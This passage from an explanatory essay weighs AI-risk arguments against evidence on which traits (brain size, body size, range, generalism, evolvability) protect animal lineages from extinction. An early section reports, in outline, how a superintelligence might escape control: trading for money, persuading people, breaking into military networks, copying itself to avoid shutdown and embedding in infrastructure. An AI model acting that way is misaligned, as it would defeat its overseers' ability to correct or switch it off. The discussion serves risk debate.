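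Zador and LeCun are therefore right that intelligence alone does not create a wish to rule, but that doesn't tell us what an intelligent system with a goal would do. They trust people to choose the goals, and mention Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. Swoboda and colleagues warn with the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food.

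LeCun later repeated his view as Meta's head of AI, predicting that humans would remain the "apex species" even after AI became more intelligent than them. He argued that the smartest people do not dominate other people. That is a fair observation about people of fairly similar ability, but it can't show what would happen if the difference were as large as the one between humans and gorillas.

### How long dependence would protect people

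Swoboda and colleagues also reply directly to Richards and colleagues. They treat the appeal to checkpoints as a popular argument with several versions. The shortest is Steven Pinker's advice for dealing with an all-powerful doomsday computer, which is "don't build one". They then consider separately what people could do before a superintelligence exists and what they could do afterwards.

They have little confidence in the later checkpoints. A superintelligence might make money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, or break into military networks. It could anticipate an attempt to switch it off and store copies of itself elsewhere. It might also become so embedded in power grids and communications that switching it off would disrupt society.

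Much of this is true by definition, since a superintelligence would be better than people at planning and persuasion. The open question is whether anyone will build one. The examples also show a system escaping its owners' control more clearly than they show it becoming independent of the human economy. A system can use money from trading to buy chips only as long as somebody makes chips, and in 2023 chipmakers still needed human workers.

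But dependence may protect people's lives without protecting their freedom. Humans depend on cattle, yet they decide where the cattle live and which ones reproduce. People need forests for much more than oxygen, yet they have cleared a large part of them. An AI system that needed human workers would have a reason to keep some people alive and able to work, but that need would not give it a reason to let them govern themselves. Ngo's conclusion about control could therefore be true even if AI depended on people.

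The protection might also be temporary. Richards and colleagues accept that a fully automated economy would remove it, so they disagree with their critics mainly about how long full automation would take and whether people would stop it in time. They expected it to take a long time because robotics was progressing far more slowly than AI. Whether AI systems still depend on people as much has to be judged from current technology.

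Swoboda and colleagues see more promise in acting before a superintelligence exists, but they doubt that people would recognise when a system was about to become dangerous, or would then agree not to build it. New abilities have appeared in AI models without warning, and developers understand little of how their models work. In 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in the development of the most powerful systems, and no leading laboratory joined it. One refusal, when the danger was still remote, is weak evidence of how developers would respond to a visible threat, but it does show that a chance to stop development is useful only if people take it.

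### Facts and definitions

Evidence could settle some of these disagreements. Geologists can investigate what plants did to the Devonian atmosphere, and ecologists can look for animals that eliminated less intelligent species. Engineers can find out which parts of the chip and power industries would stop without human labour.

Other disagreements are about words. Richards and colleagues deny that species dominate one another, partly because biologists mostly use "dominance" for relationships within a species. Russell is concerned with one species' power over the fate of another. Both can be right, and fossil evidence can't settle the disagreement.

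"Intelligence" is harder to apply, because the claim that less intelligent species have eliminated more intelligent ones requires a way to compare a plant with a fish. In an interview with MIT's Poggio Lab after his book *What Is Intelligence?* came out in 2025, Agüera y Arcas said that it makes little sense to deny that mushrooms or bacteria are intelligent, since everything alive models its environment in some way. This view makes the comparison harder. He could still hold that fish are more intelligent than plants, but he would need a measure that applies to both.

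According to the Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he now defines intelligence as the ability to predict and influence the future, which is close to what Russell means by power. If influence is part of intelligence, it is almost true by definition that a more intelligent lineage has more control over what happens. Devonian plants are then a strange case, because they influenced the whole planet without predicting anything. Under Zador and LeCun's definition, a more intelligent system need not have more control, because it may be good at pursuing goals and still have no goal that requires much influence.

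### What Agüera y Arcas thought two years later

Agüera y Arcas has kept most of the position he took in 2023. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, the online version of his book's last chapter, he again denies that there are dominance hierarchies between species. In his view, a dominance hierarchy is only a way for aggressive animals of the same species to avoid constant fights. He asks whether farmers dominate wheat or wheat dominates farmers, and cites the anthropologist James C. Scott, who argued for the latter because agriculture damaged farmers' health and freedom.

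He makes a partial exception for AI. He thinks it would be absurd to ask whether wheat or a cat is in charge of people, but "not necessarily" absurd to ask the same about AI, because AI models can imitate every aspect of human behaviour, including jealousy and control. He still thinks they have no reason to compete with people for food or mates, and that they depend on human society even more than humans do.

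He now gives mutualism a larger role. He describes AI as a major evolutionary transition, a term the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry use for events such as the origin of complex cells and multicellular animals. In such a transition, entities that once reproduced independently combine into a larger whole and can then reproduce only as part of it. They divide the work, and new ways of storing and passing on information appear.

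The comparison does not fit AI well yet, since people can still have children without help from machines. It is also not wholly comforting, because a cell that joins a larger organism gains protection but loses its independence, and the organism can replace it. Agüera y Arcas compares city dwellers, who could not survive alone, to the cells of a body.

He has not become much more worried about extinction. In Antikythera, he places hostile superintelligence between an asteroid strike and the dangers of nuclear war and climate change, but nowhere near the last two, citing the Noema essay. His expectations about technology have changed more. In 2023 he and his co-authors thought robotics was unlikely to advance as fast as AI, which was one reason they expected full automation to be so far off. By 2025 he expected AI systems to have robot bodies soon and to take on "an enormous range of intelligent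 physical work". If he is right, people have less time before the point when, according to the 2023 essay, AI might no longer need them.

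## Do larger brains and flexible behaviour protect a species from extinction?

Biologists usually study intelligence and adaptability together, although the two are alternatives in Megginson's saying. Their main hypothesis, the cognitive buffer, is that a large brain helps an animal survive changes in its surroundings by giving it behavioural flexibility, the ability to change its behaviour within its lifetime. Simon Ducatez and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Behavioural plasticity is associated with reduced extinction risk in birds*. Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, use sponges as tools for finding food. After a heatwave, these dolphins were more likely to survive than dolphins that didn't use tools.

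If large brains usually protect species from extinction, large-brained lineages should persist longer than others. Evidence from birds mostly fits this prediction, but evidence from mammals is mixed, and several studies found that living species with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction.

### Measuring brains, flexibility and risk

Large animals tend to have large brains, so researchers compare each species' brain with the usual size for its body. Fristoe, Iwaniuk and Botero (2017), in *Big brains stabilize populations and facilitate colonization of variable habitats in birds*, fitted this line to 2,062 bird species:

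ln(brain mass) = −2.48 + 0.59 ln(body mass).

For a 100-gram bird, the equation gives a brain of about 1.3 grams. If the bird's brain actually weighs 2.6 grams, its relative brain size is about 0.7, the difference between the natural logarithms of the two brain weights. Researchers can measure brain size from a skull by taping over the holes where the nerves pass through, filling the skull with lead shot and measuring the volume of the shot.

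A straight line may not correctly describe how brain size relates to body size, at least in mammals. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found that the relationship is curved even on logarithmic scales, because brain size rises less steeply with body size in larger species. A very large mammal can therefore fall below the straight line even if its brain is normal for its size. They conclude that biologists need to revisit earlier findings about relative brain size, which include most of the mammal findings described below.

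Ornithologists measure behavioural flexibility by counting reports of birds feeding in new ways. Ducatez and colleagues used more than 3,800 such innovations from 204 journals published between 1960 and 2018. A behaviour counted if the observer described it with words such as "novel" or "not noted before". In one report, a Himalayan griffon, a vulture that normally eats carrion, fed on pine needles. In another, cormorants at a New Zealand wharf timed their fishing to the ferries because the propeller currents confused the fish.

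Neither brain size nor the innovation count measures intelligence directly. Brains of equal size can differ in structure, and an innovation is counted only if someone sees and publishes it. *Problem-solving skills are predicted by technical innovations in the wild* (2024) reports tests on 203 birds of 15 species. The species that were better at extracting food from puzzles had larger brains and more "technical" innovations (new techniques rather than new foods). But a species' scores for learning, relearning when the cues changed, and self-control were unrelated to its brain size or its innovations. The two measures therefore seem to reflect one kind of problem-solving, but not these other abilities that people count as intelligence.

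The measures don't always correlate with each other either. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* (2021) found no correlation between brain size and the rate of innovation (r = −0.05) in 144 bird species that people had introduced to new regions.

Extinction is usually too slow to observe, so most studies of living animals use the Red List of the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN). It ranks species from Least Concern to Critically Endangered based on their numbers, their range and whether they are declining. These categories estimate risk under present conditions, in which people cause most of the threats.

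Researchers also have to allow for shared ancestry. Many parrots have large brains and many are endangered, but parrots inherited their large brains from common ancestors, along with many other traits. If trappers prize parrots for their feathers, the whole family will be in danger for a reason unrelated to brains. Treating each species as a separate test would then greatly exaggerate the evidence that large brains raise extinction risk. Statistical models correct for this by using a family tree and assuming that close relatives resemble each other.

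### Birds that try new foods

Ducatez and colleagues compared 8,641 bird species and found that those with at least one recorded innovation were at lower risk of extinction than the rest. Among the 1,248 innovative species, those with more innovations were at lower risk. Innovative species were also more likely to have stable or growing populations.

People watch some birds much more than others, which could bias the results. A common garden bird has many chances to be seen doing something new and is also unlikely to be endangered. Ducatez and colleagues corrected for the number of scientific papers on each species and for whether it lives in cities. They also repeated the analysis without species that had ten or fewer papers, and most of the results held. The correction may still be incomplete, since observers rarely see a bird that has become very scarce.

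Species that had only added a new food to their diet were also at lower risk, and their risk was not substantially different from that of species that had invented new techniques. The puzzle tests linked brain size to new techniques in particular, so part of the benefit may come from a readiness to eat unfamiliar things, which needs less intelligence than inventing a technique. But Ducatez and colleagues did correct for how many types of food each species normally eats.

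For each of the three main threats, Ducatez and colleagues compared exposed species with unexposed ones. Innovation reduced the effect of habitat destruction, but it made no difference to how well birds withstood invasive species or overexploitation, such as hunting. This makes sense because every innovation in the count concerns feeding. A bird that can switch to new food may survive in a cleared forest, but switching won't protect it from hunters. The difference between threats may also explain why a 2003 study of birds by Nicolakakis, Sol and Lefebvre found no link between flexibility and extinction risk.

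### Changeable climates and unfamiliar places

A population whose numbers fluctuate widely is more likely to die out in a bad year, so Fristoe and colleagues tested whether large-brained birds have steadier populations. They used the North American Breeding Bird Survey, in which volunteers count birds along the same routes each year, to estimate how much the numbers of 126 land bird species fluctuated from year to year around their long-term trends.

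The part of their model that concerns brains is

stability = … − 0.01 B + 0.06 V + 0.08 B V,

where B is relative brain size and V is how variable the climate is. The first two coefficients are too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but the third has a standard error of only 0.02. A one-unit increase in B therefore changes stability by −0.01 + 0.08V. Where V is near zero, a larger brain makes no difference. Where V is high, small-brained species have much less stable populations, while large-brained species stay about as steady as they are elsewhere. The whole model, which also includes migration and lifespan, explains about 22% of the differences in stability.

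This result supports the idea that a large brain helps an animal cope with change. Fristoe and colleagues also examined the evolutionary history of 1,288 non-migratory species and found that variable climates probably weren't the reason large brains evolved. Parrots and hornbills, for example, evolved large brains without any sign that their ancestors lived in especially variable climates. But large-brained lineages were more likely to move into variable habitats, or to survive in places that became variable.

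Introduced animals provide a more direct test. When people release a species in a new country, it either establishes a population or dies out. Daniel Sol and colleagues compared many introductions and found that larger-brained species established populations more often, first in birds and later in mammals. *Larger brain size indirectly increases vulnerability to extinction in mammals* (Gonzalez-Voyer, González-Suárez and colleagues, 2016) cites these results among the known advantages of large brains, along with lower death rates. *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions* reports a similar advantage for innovative birds.

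Introductions of species to new places are probably the closest test of Megginson's claim about adjusting to a changed environment. Intelligence seems to help, as far as brain size measures it. But an introduction tests whether a small group can survive its first years in a new place, and a lineage that lasts a million years also has to survive diseases, competitors and long changes in climate.

### Brains and the extinctions of the last ice age

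Many of the world's largest land animals died out between about 115,000 and 500 years ago, as the climate changed and humans spread. In *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction*, Dembitzer, Castiglione and colleagues (2022) compared the brain sizes of 50 of these extinct mammal species with those of 291 living ones. They estimated brain size from the volume of the cavity inside the skull, because brains don't fossilise.

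Living species had brains 83% larger, on average, than extinct species of the same body size. The difference fell to 53% when the researchers allowed for differences between orders, the large groups such as primates and carnivores, and to 14% when they used a full family tree. Much of the original gap therefore came from the loss of whole small-brained groups. The 14% difference is still statistically significant, and it is the best of the three estimates of the effect of brain size alone.

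Body size mattered more than brain size. A model that used only body mass and ancestry separated the extinct species from the survivors well (R² = 0.81), and adding brain size raised R² to 0.84. Dembitzer and colleagues think brain size helps explain which of the large species survived. For example, the American mastodon had a relatively small brain and died out, while the larger-brained African and Asian elephants still exist.

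Geography might also explain why small-brained animals died out more often. Several of the small-brained groups, including the giant ground sloths, the armoured glyptodonts and the relatives of kangaroos and wombats, lived in South America or Australia. Those continents lost the most species, and their animals had no experience of human hunters. Dembitzer and colleagues suggest that small brains made these animals more vulnerable to the new conditions, but they might have died out even with larger brains.

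The curve that Venditti and colleagues found could also explain some of the difference. The extinct species in the sample weighed between 11 and 11,000 kilograms, and the living ones between 1.4 and 3,850. A straight line would tend to make the heaviest animals look small-brained, and more of those were extinct.

### Large-brained mammals in danger today

Eric Abelson (2016), in *Brain size is correlated with endangerment status in mammals*, found that living mammals with larger brains for their size were more likely to be endangered, and that the link was strongest in small-bodied species. Live Science's *Big-Brained Mammals at Greatest Risk of Extinction* gives the Channel Island fox of California as an example and reports that his main sample contained 1,679 animals from 160 species. He found the same pattern in a second set of more than 600 species, according to Inquirer's *Big-brained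 mammals more likely to go extinct*. This correlation doesn't establish that large brains are the cause.

Abelson had reached a different conclusion in an earlier conference presentation. According to Gizmodo, that analysis covered 147 living species from North America and 229 living and extinct carnivores from the past 40 million years. In both groups, mammals under 10 kilograms seemed to benefit from a large brain. Scientific American's *Mostly the Big-Brained Survive* suggested that, among small mammals such as rodents, big-brained species might outlast the others. The later result for small living mammals was the opposite, which suggests that the answer depends on which species are studied.

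Abelson's conclusion about the past has changed less. In a later study of 224 carnivore species, he found that doubling the brain size of a weasel-sized animal considerably reduced its odds of extinction at any given time. It made little difference for the largest 10% of species, according to UT Austin's *A big brain was a good thing for ancient carnivores*. He concludes that a large brain was an advantage over the past 40 million years, when extinctions were rare, but is now a disadvantage.

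*Testing hypotheses of marsupial brain size variation using phylogenetic multiple imputations* (2021) found that among large marsupials, vulnerable species had larger brains than other species, while among small marsupials they had smaller brains. This is nearly the reverse of Abelson's result, in which small species with large brains were most at risk.

Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues tried to trace how brain size affects extinction risk using path analysis, which compares several possible diagrams of cause and effect with the data. In their sample of 474 mammal species from 21 orders, larger brains were associated with longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters, which in turn were associated with a higher risk of extinction. They found no direct effect of brain size on risk, even when they analysed different threats separately. In primates, however, larger brains raised the risk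 directly as well as indirectly.

### Why a large brain is expensive

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. The adult human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses nearly 20% of its energy. A mammal mother supplies most of the energy for growing her offspring's brains, first in the womb and then through milk. Larger-brained mammals therefore take longer to raise each offspring and tend to have fewer.

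Because these are comparisons between species, something else might explain both the large brains and the slow reproduction. But an experiment with guppies shows that larger brains can reduce reproduction. Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred some lines of guppies for larger brains and others for smaller ones. The large-brained lines had 19% fewer offspring, according to Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, who in 2016 knew of no other experimental evidence that a larger brain has a drawback.

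Slow reproduction makes a population less able to recover from losses. If a drought halves a population that can grow by 20% a year, it recovers in about four years. A population that can grow by only 2% a year needs 35 years, and another drought may come before then. Hunting can be worse because it continues year after year. If hunters take 5% of the animals each year, the faster-growing population can easily replace them, but the slower-growing one will shrink until the hunting stops or the animals are gone.

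Data from Iran are consistent with this. *Hunting and persecution drive mammal declines in Iran* compares six possible predictors of extinction risk in 156 mammal species. Vulnerability to hunting was most strongly linked to risk, and species with larger litters were at lower risk.

Large brains may also keep populations sparse. Land mammals with larger brains tend to live at lower densities than other species with similar diets and body sizes, according to the University of Reading's *Survival of the thickest*, possibly because each animal needs more food. A forest of a given size then holds fewer animals, so a smaller loss can eliminate them. *The impact of environmental factors on the evolution of brain size* found that carnivore species with larger brains for their size also occupy smaller geographic ranges, and a small range is one of the criteria the IUCN uses to list a species as threatened.

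### How brains can both help and harm

A large brain can protect an animal while its costs put the species at risk. The total effect of brain size on risk is

total effect = direct effect + Σ aᵢ bᵢ,

where aᵢ is the effect of brain size on a trait such as weaning age, and bᵢ is the effect of that trait on risk. Suppose that a one-unit increase in brain size directly lowers a species' risk score by 0.2. Suppose it also raises weaning age by 0.5 units, each of which raises the risk score by 0.6. The total effect is −0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = +0.1, so the larger brain leaves the species slightly worse off. Researchers who compare species with the same weaning age will see only the benefit of 0.2, while those who ignore weaning age will see only the net harm of 0.1.

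The studies disagree partly because they treat slow reproduction differently. Ducatez and colleagues compared innovative birds with others after allowing for body size and generation length, which removes much of the effect of slow reproduction on extinction risk. Abelson's result for mammals probably includes that effect. But Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues looked for a direct benefit of larger brains in mammals and found none, so slow reproduction can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps brain size is a poorer guide to flexible behaviour than a count of innovations.

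The type of threat also matters. Sol points out in McGill University's *Innovative birds are less vulnerable to extinction* that innovative birds have long generations, which makes them more vulnerable to hunting. Such a bird may do well where farmers are clearing forests but badly where people hunt. *Threat Diversity Will Erode Mammalian Phylogenetic Diversity in the Near Future* reports a similar contrast in primates, where the species at risk from hunting tend to be large and those at risk from logging tend to be ecologically inflexible.

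The ice-age results are harder to reconcile with the rest. Dembitzer and colleagues did not adjust separately for slow reproduction, yet they found that large-brained species survived more often. They infer that the benefits of large brains outweighed the drawbacks. If hunting caused many of those extinctions, as many researchers think, large brains must have offered some protection against hunters. But innovation doesn't seem to protect birds from overexploitation today, perhaps because modern hunters have guns, which leave even a clever animal little chance to learn from experience.

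The ice-age extinctions may also have affected the results for living mammals. If most of the large, small-brained species are gone, few remain to compare with large-brained species. The benefit of a large brain would then be hard to detect, while its costs would remain visible. No one can test this with the Red List alone, because it ranks only species' current risks.

### Bodies before brains

Mammals did well for millions of years without especially large brains. After an asteroid struck the Earth 66 million years ago and most dinosaurs died out, the surviving mammals spread into vacant niches. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Ornella Bertrand and colleagues (2022) used scans of fossil skulls to track how mammal brains changed. At first, the bodies of placental mammals grew faster than their brains, so their relative brain size fell. Later,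 in the Eocene epoch, several lineages independently evolved much larger brains, mostly through growth in the regions that process the senses.

*Onychodectes*, a mammal that lived soon after the extinction, fits this account. Its neocortex, the part of the brain that supports learning and memory in living mammals, was small relative to the rest of its brain, according to *A Digital Endocranial Cast of the Early Paleocene (Puercan) 'Archaic' Mammal Onychodectes*.

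Bertrand and colleagues think larger bodies were more useful while there were vacant niches to fill, and that larger brains became a net advantage once competition increased. The fossils show the order of events more clearly than the reason for it. They also don't show whether brain size helped some mammals survive the extinction itself, since the traits that help a lineage survive a disaster can differ from those that help it spread afterwards. But they are evidence against the idea that mammals took over from the dinosaurs because of a sudden growth in intelligence.

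### Beyond the range of animal brains

Mammal brains range from less than 0.1 grams in the Etruscan shrew to more than 9 kilograms in some whales, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The range is much narrower relative to body size. The encephalization quotient is an animal's brain size divided by the size expected for its body. *Necdin*, a review of a protein found in neurons, gives a quotient of about 0.25 for mammals of the dinosaurs' time and more than 7 for humans, the highest of any known species.

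A correlation within this range does not reliably predict what happens outside it. For example, a straight line between brain and body size fits most mammals well enough that researchers have used it routinely, but it gives misleading results for the largest species. The effect of brain size on extinction is even less regular. It changes with the climate, the threat and the size of the animal, so there is no single trend to extend to a being far more intelligent than humans.

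Humans are already an exception to the pattern among mammals. They grow up slowly and usually have one child at a time, which the findings of Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues would suggest makes them vulnerable. Yet there are more than eight billion people, because farming, medicine and accumulated knowledge have largely removed the limits that slow reproduction places on other apes. Defenders of the capability argument expect such exceptions where the difference in ability is very large. But brain size alone can't explain the human exception, since Neanderthals had brains about as large as modern humans' and died out.

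Nearly all these studies also concern how a species' brain affects its own survival, whereas the capability argument is about what happens to other species. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* (Faurby, Silvestro and colleagues, 2020) is an exception. Hominins are humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees. The paper reports that over the past four million years, large carnivores in East Africa went extinct at higher rates as hominin brains grew and as the vegetation changed. This is some evidence that a lineage can endanger others as its brain grows beyond the usual range. But hominins may also have become more numerous, eaten more meat or made better tools, and any of these changes could explain the correlation.

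## Do body size, wide range and fast evolution protect a lineage?

Megginson's saying ranks adaptability above both strength and intelligence. Nobody can test the strength of an extinct animal, so biologists usually study body size instead. Body size is an imperfect substitute because a larger animal also needs more food and may breed more slowly. Adaptability is even harder to measure as a single trait. A species can withstand change by changing its behaviour, but also because it already lives in many places, eats many kinds of food or evolves quickly. Researchers study each of these separately.

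### Body size in the sea

Shelled sea animals fossilise well, so they provide large samples. In *Reduced strength and increased variability of extinction selectivity during mass extinctions*, Monarrez, Heim and Payne (2023) compared body size and geographic range as predictors of extinction in 6,562 genera (groups of closely related species) that lived on the sea floor between 485 million and 1 million years ago. The genera belonged to five classes: bivalves such as clams, gastropods such as snails, trilobites, and two classes of brachiopods, which have two shells like clams but are only distantly related to them.

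A genus that survived can look extinct if nobody has found its later fossils. Monarrez and colleagues therefore used a method that ecologists apply to tagged animals, which estimates the chance of survival separately from the chance of being seen again. If 90% of genera survive an interval and palaeontologists find half of the survivors, 45% will turn up in the later rocks, although only 10% have died out.

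Between mass extinctions, smaller bivalves and gastropods were more likely to die out than larger ones. Size made no clear difference in the other three classes. Large size may have helped because small sea animals tend to have fewer offspring and spread less far. Among mammals, by contrast, large species usually breed more slowly.

Mass extinctions changed the pattern differently in each class. In the five largest extinctions, big trilobites did worse than small ones and small gastropods did worse than big ones, while size had no measurable effect on bivalves or brachiopods. *Selectivity of mass extinctions*, a review by Payne, Al Aswad and colleagues (2023), reports that the extinction at the end of the Cretaceous, which killed most dinosaurs, eliminated larger fish, lizards and snakes more often than smaller ones. *Shared patterns in body size declines among crinoids* reports that sea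 lilies and their relatives lost large genera in the Late Ordovician, about 445 million years ago, when 43 of 55 genera died out and the 12 survivors were smaller on average. According to *Cephalopod body size and macroecology through deep time*, every major mass extinction that ammonites and their relatives went through reduced their maximum size but had little effect on the size of nautiluses and their relatives.

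### Mammals before and after human hunters

Until recently, body size had little effect on how long land mammal species lasted. In *Laws of macroevolutionary expansion*, Žliobaitė (2024) found that the duration of a fossil mammal species was effectively independent of its body mass.

This changed within roughly the last 125,000 years. *Body size downgrading of mammals over the late Quaternary* (2018), by Felisa Smith and colleagues, covers five intervals from then until 200 years in the future, the last based on projections. Larger mammals were more likely to die out in every interval and on every continent, whatever they ate. In some comparisons, the mammals that died out were on average 100 to 1,000 times as heavy as those that survived, according to Stanford's *When did humans start influencing biodiversity?*. Popular Archaeology's *Humans have been driving a global reduction in mammal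 size* reports that the average mass of a North American mammal fell from 98.0 to 7.6 kilograms.

Smith's co-author Kate Lyons told the University of New Mexico that earlier changes in climate had not affected large mammals disproportionately in this way. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* reports that small land animals, sea creatures and plants lost few species in this period. It describes the causes as still controversial, although in most recent work researchers accept that humans contributed. Hunting would explain the pattern well, because large animals provide more meat and breed slowly. Payne and colleagues note that today's threats to marine animals are also more concentrated on large species than in any of the five largest mass extinctions.

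The effect of size can reverse within the same group of animals. *Predictors of extinction risk in large tropical forest mammals* reports that larger species were more likely to die out worldwide and over the long term, but more likely to survive in particular places and over short periods. Larger species may have this local advantage because their longer lives let them outlast a few bad years.

### How selection for size can endanger a lineage

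The dog family, the canids, appeared in North America about 40 million years ago and diversified into more than 130 species in three subfamilies, two of which are now extinct. *Dietary specialization is linked to reduced species durations* reports that both extinct subfamilies started with small animals that ate many foods and later produced large ones that ate mostly meat. The most carnivorous of these species had lost most of their grinding teeth. According to the paper, species with specialized diets lasted for less time than other canids.

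*A New Large Hyainailourine from the Bartonian of Europe* summarises an explanation by Blaire Van Valkenburgh and colleagues of how large size can make carnivores vulnerable. Larger carnivores can kill larger prey, so natural selection favours larger bodies. But a large carnivore needs so much energy that it comes to depend on large prey, and its teeth and jaws become specialised for meat. Its populations are also sparse. If the prey disappears, the species can't easily return to a mixed diet with those teeth.

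Each step toward becoming a large meat-eater can help the animals that take it, much as Lewontin's mouse genes spread while making the population more likely to die out. In *Iterative evolution of large-bodied hypercarnivory in canids benefits species but not clades*, Balisi and Van Valkenburgh (2020) found that something limited the diversification of large meat-eaters in two of the dog family's three subfamilies. (A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants.) A trait that helps animals win contests now can therefore reduce the number of their descendants much later.

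### Wide geographic range

A wide range protected marine animals far more than size did. In all five classes that Monarrez and colleagues studied, genera with narrow ranges were much more likely to die out in ordinary times than widespread ones. They measured range as the greatest distance between fossils of the same genus in the same time interval. The usual explanation is that a widespread genus can lose all its members in one region, for example when the sea level falls, and still survive in another.

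Their results are in log-odds. If b is the coefficient for range, a genus whose range is one standard deviation wider than average has eᵇ times the odds of extinction of a genus with an average range. A coefficient of −0.7, for example, would halve the odds, lowering a 20% risk to about 11%.

In *The effect of geographic range on extinction risk* (2007), Payne and Seth Finnegan had earlier used about 500 million years of sea-floor fossils to test whether a wide range helped genera survive. They found that widespread genera survived more often for the great majority of that time. The advantage remained when they allowed for each genus's number of species and abundance. Allowing for the number of species matters because a genus with many species usually covers more ground, and having many species could protect it even if they all lived in the same place.

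Causation could also run the other way, since a genus that lasts longer has more time to spread. Researchers can reduce this problem by measuring range in one interval and survival into the next, instead of comparing a genus's greatest range with its whole lifespan. Žliobaitė compared greatest range with whole lifespan for mammal species and found only a very mild correlation. Some species spread widely and soon died out, while others lasted a long time without becoming widespread.

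A wide geographic range offers less protection during mass extinctions, because warming, acidic seas or a dust-filled sky can affect every region at once. In the analysis by Monarrez and colleagues, the advantage of a wide range shrank during mass extinctions in bivalves and gastropods, and was too small to detect in trilobites and both classes of brachiopods. The evidence for a change is much stronger for the bivalves and gastropods, because the best-fitting models for the other three classes used the same effect of range for ordinary times and mass extinctions. The comparison also includes only five mass extinctions, against 81 ordinary intervals.

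*Extinction and the spatial dynamics of biodiversity* (Jablonski, 2008) reaches a similar conclusion from data on the end of the Cretaceous. Many traits stopped protecting lineages in mass extinctions, but a wide range still helped whole clades. A clade can be widespread even if each of its species lives in a small area, so its survival doesn't require any one species to tolerate many environments.

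### Generalists and specialists

A species can also spread its risks by using many foods or habitats. In *Remodeling the Fossil Record*, Smits (2017) found that generalist mammal species in North America lasted longer on average than specialists over roughly the past 66 million years, after he allowed for shared ancestry and for when each species appeared. He also found that only some of the traits that endanger living mammals also endangered earlier ones, which fits the recent change in the effect of body size.

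Smits found a similar advantage among brachiopods of the Palaeozoic era, which ended about 252 million years ago. Genera that lived in several kinds of environment survived better than those that lived in only one. However, range and environmental preference mattered more when extinction was more intense, the opposite of the weakening that Monarrez and colleagues describe. The two analyses use different methods, and brachiopods are among the classes for which the evidence of weakening is poor, so it is unclear whether range protects them less in a crisis.

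Generalists can have a disadvantage that doesn't show up in counts of survivors. An animal that eats many foods may be worse at getting any one of them than a specialist, and the specialist may become more common where that food is plentiful. Specialists can therefore keep evolving from generalists even if they tend to die out sooner.

### Evolving fast enough

A population that cannot live in its new environment may still escape extinction by evolving, which biologists call evolutionary rescue. For example, an antibiotic kills most of the bacteria in a population or stops them from dividing, so the population shrinks. A few may already carry a variant that lets them tolerate the drug, or a mutation may produce one during the decline. If the resistant bacteria multiply before they all die by chance, the population recovers. Its size therefore follows a U-shaped curve, which *Evolutionary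 rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* credits Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez, who tested rescue in yeast, with describing.

In *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, Orr and Unckless (2014) calculated the chance of rescue after a sudden change when adaptation depends on a single gene. A simpler calculation illustrates what decides the outcome. If a population of N individuals shrinks by a fraction d in every generation, all the generations together contain N/d individuals. Suppose that each has a chance u of carrying a new mutation that would save the population, and that each such mutation has a chance p of spreading instead of being lost. The chance of rescue is then about

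P = 1 − e^(−upN/d).

If u is 1 in 100,000 and p is 1 in 10, a population of 10,000 that loses a tenth of its members each generation has just under a 10% chance of rescue. A population of one million in the same situation would almost certainly recover. If the population of 10,000 lost half its members each generation instead, its chance would be 2%.

Helpful variants that exist before the change can greatly improve a population's odds, because it does not have to wait for a mutation. If 20 individuals in the smaller population already carry such a variant, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of founding a lasting line, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

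Fast evolution therefore depends on population size and variation as well as breeding speed. Large animals are at a disadvantage because they usually have smaller populations and longer generations. If drought shrinks a population by 5% a year, a species with one-year generations loses 5% of its population per generation, but one with 20-year generations loses about 64%.

Biologists have much less evidence of rescue in the wild. Chance affects every extinction, so they need many populations to estimate how often rescue occurs, and must follow them for many generations. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* explains that they must also show that the population recovered because it evolved and not because conditions improved. Populations that survive pesticides, antibiotics or severe pollution provide clearer evidence, since researchers can show that the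 stress was acute and is still present.

When comparing lineages, it also matters that rescue works only if some members of a population already have, or soon produce offspring with, a genetic variant that lets them survive. If no available mutation would do this, no amount of breeding helps.

### Do old lineages become harder to kill?

If evolution keeps improving the members of a lineage, one might expect old lineages to survive better than young ones. In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed instead that a lineage's risk of extinction doesn't depend on its age, as long as its ecological circumstances stay comparable. This is his law of constant extinction. The share of lineages that survive to age t is

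S(t) = e^(−μt),

where μ is the constant risk per unit of time. A graph of the logarithm of S against age is a straight line. If 10% of species in a group die out every 100,000 years, a species that has already lasted five million years has the same 10% risk over the next 100,000 years as one that has just appeared.

Van Valen explained the law with the Red Queen hypothesis, named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place. A species adapts, but its competitors, predators and parasites adapt too, so it gains no lasting advantage. Over millions of years, its members may become better suited to their surroundings without their lineage becoming any less likely to go extinct.

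Researchers also use the constant-risk model to estimate the risk of human extinction from natural causes. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* rules out an annual risk above about 1 in 14,500. At that rate, a species would have roughly a one in a million chance of lasting 200,000 years. The bound applies only to natural risks that have been present all along, not to new ones.

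Tests of the law have produced conflicting results. Žliobaitė plotted the survival of fossil mammal species and found nearly straight lines, as the law predicts, in the six largest orders, including rodents, carnivores and primates. But Smits found that extinction risk rose with a species' age in North American mammals. Risk also appears to rise with age among humans and their extinct relatives in Žliobaitė's data, though she warns that the sample is small and that researchers may have named too many species from too few fossils.

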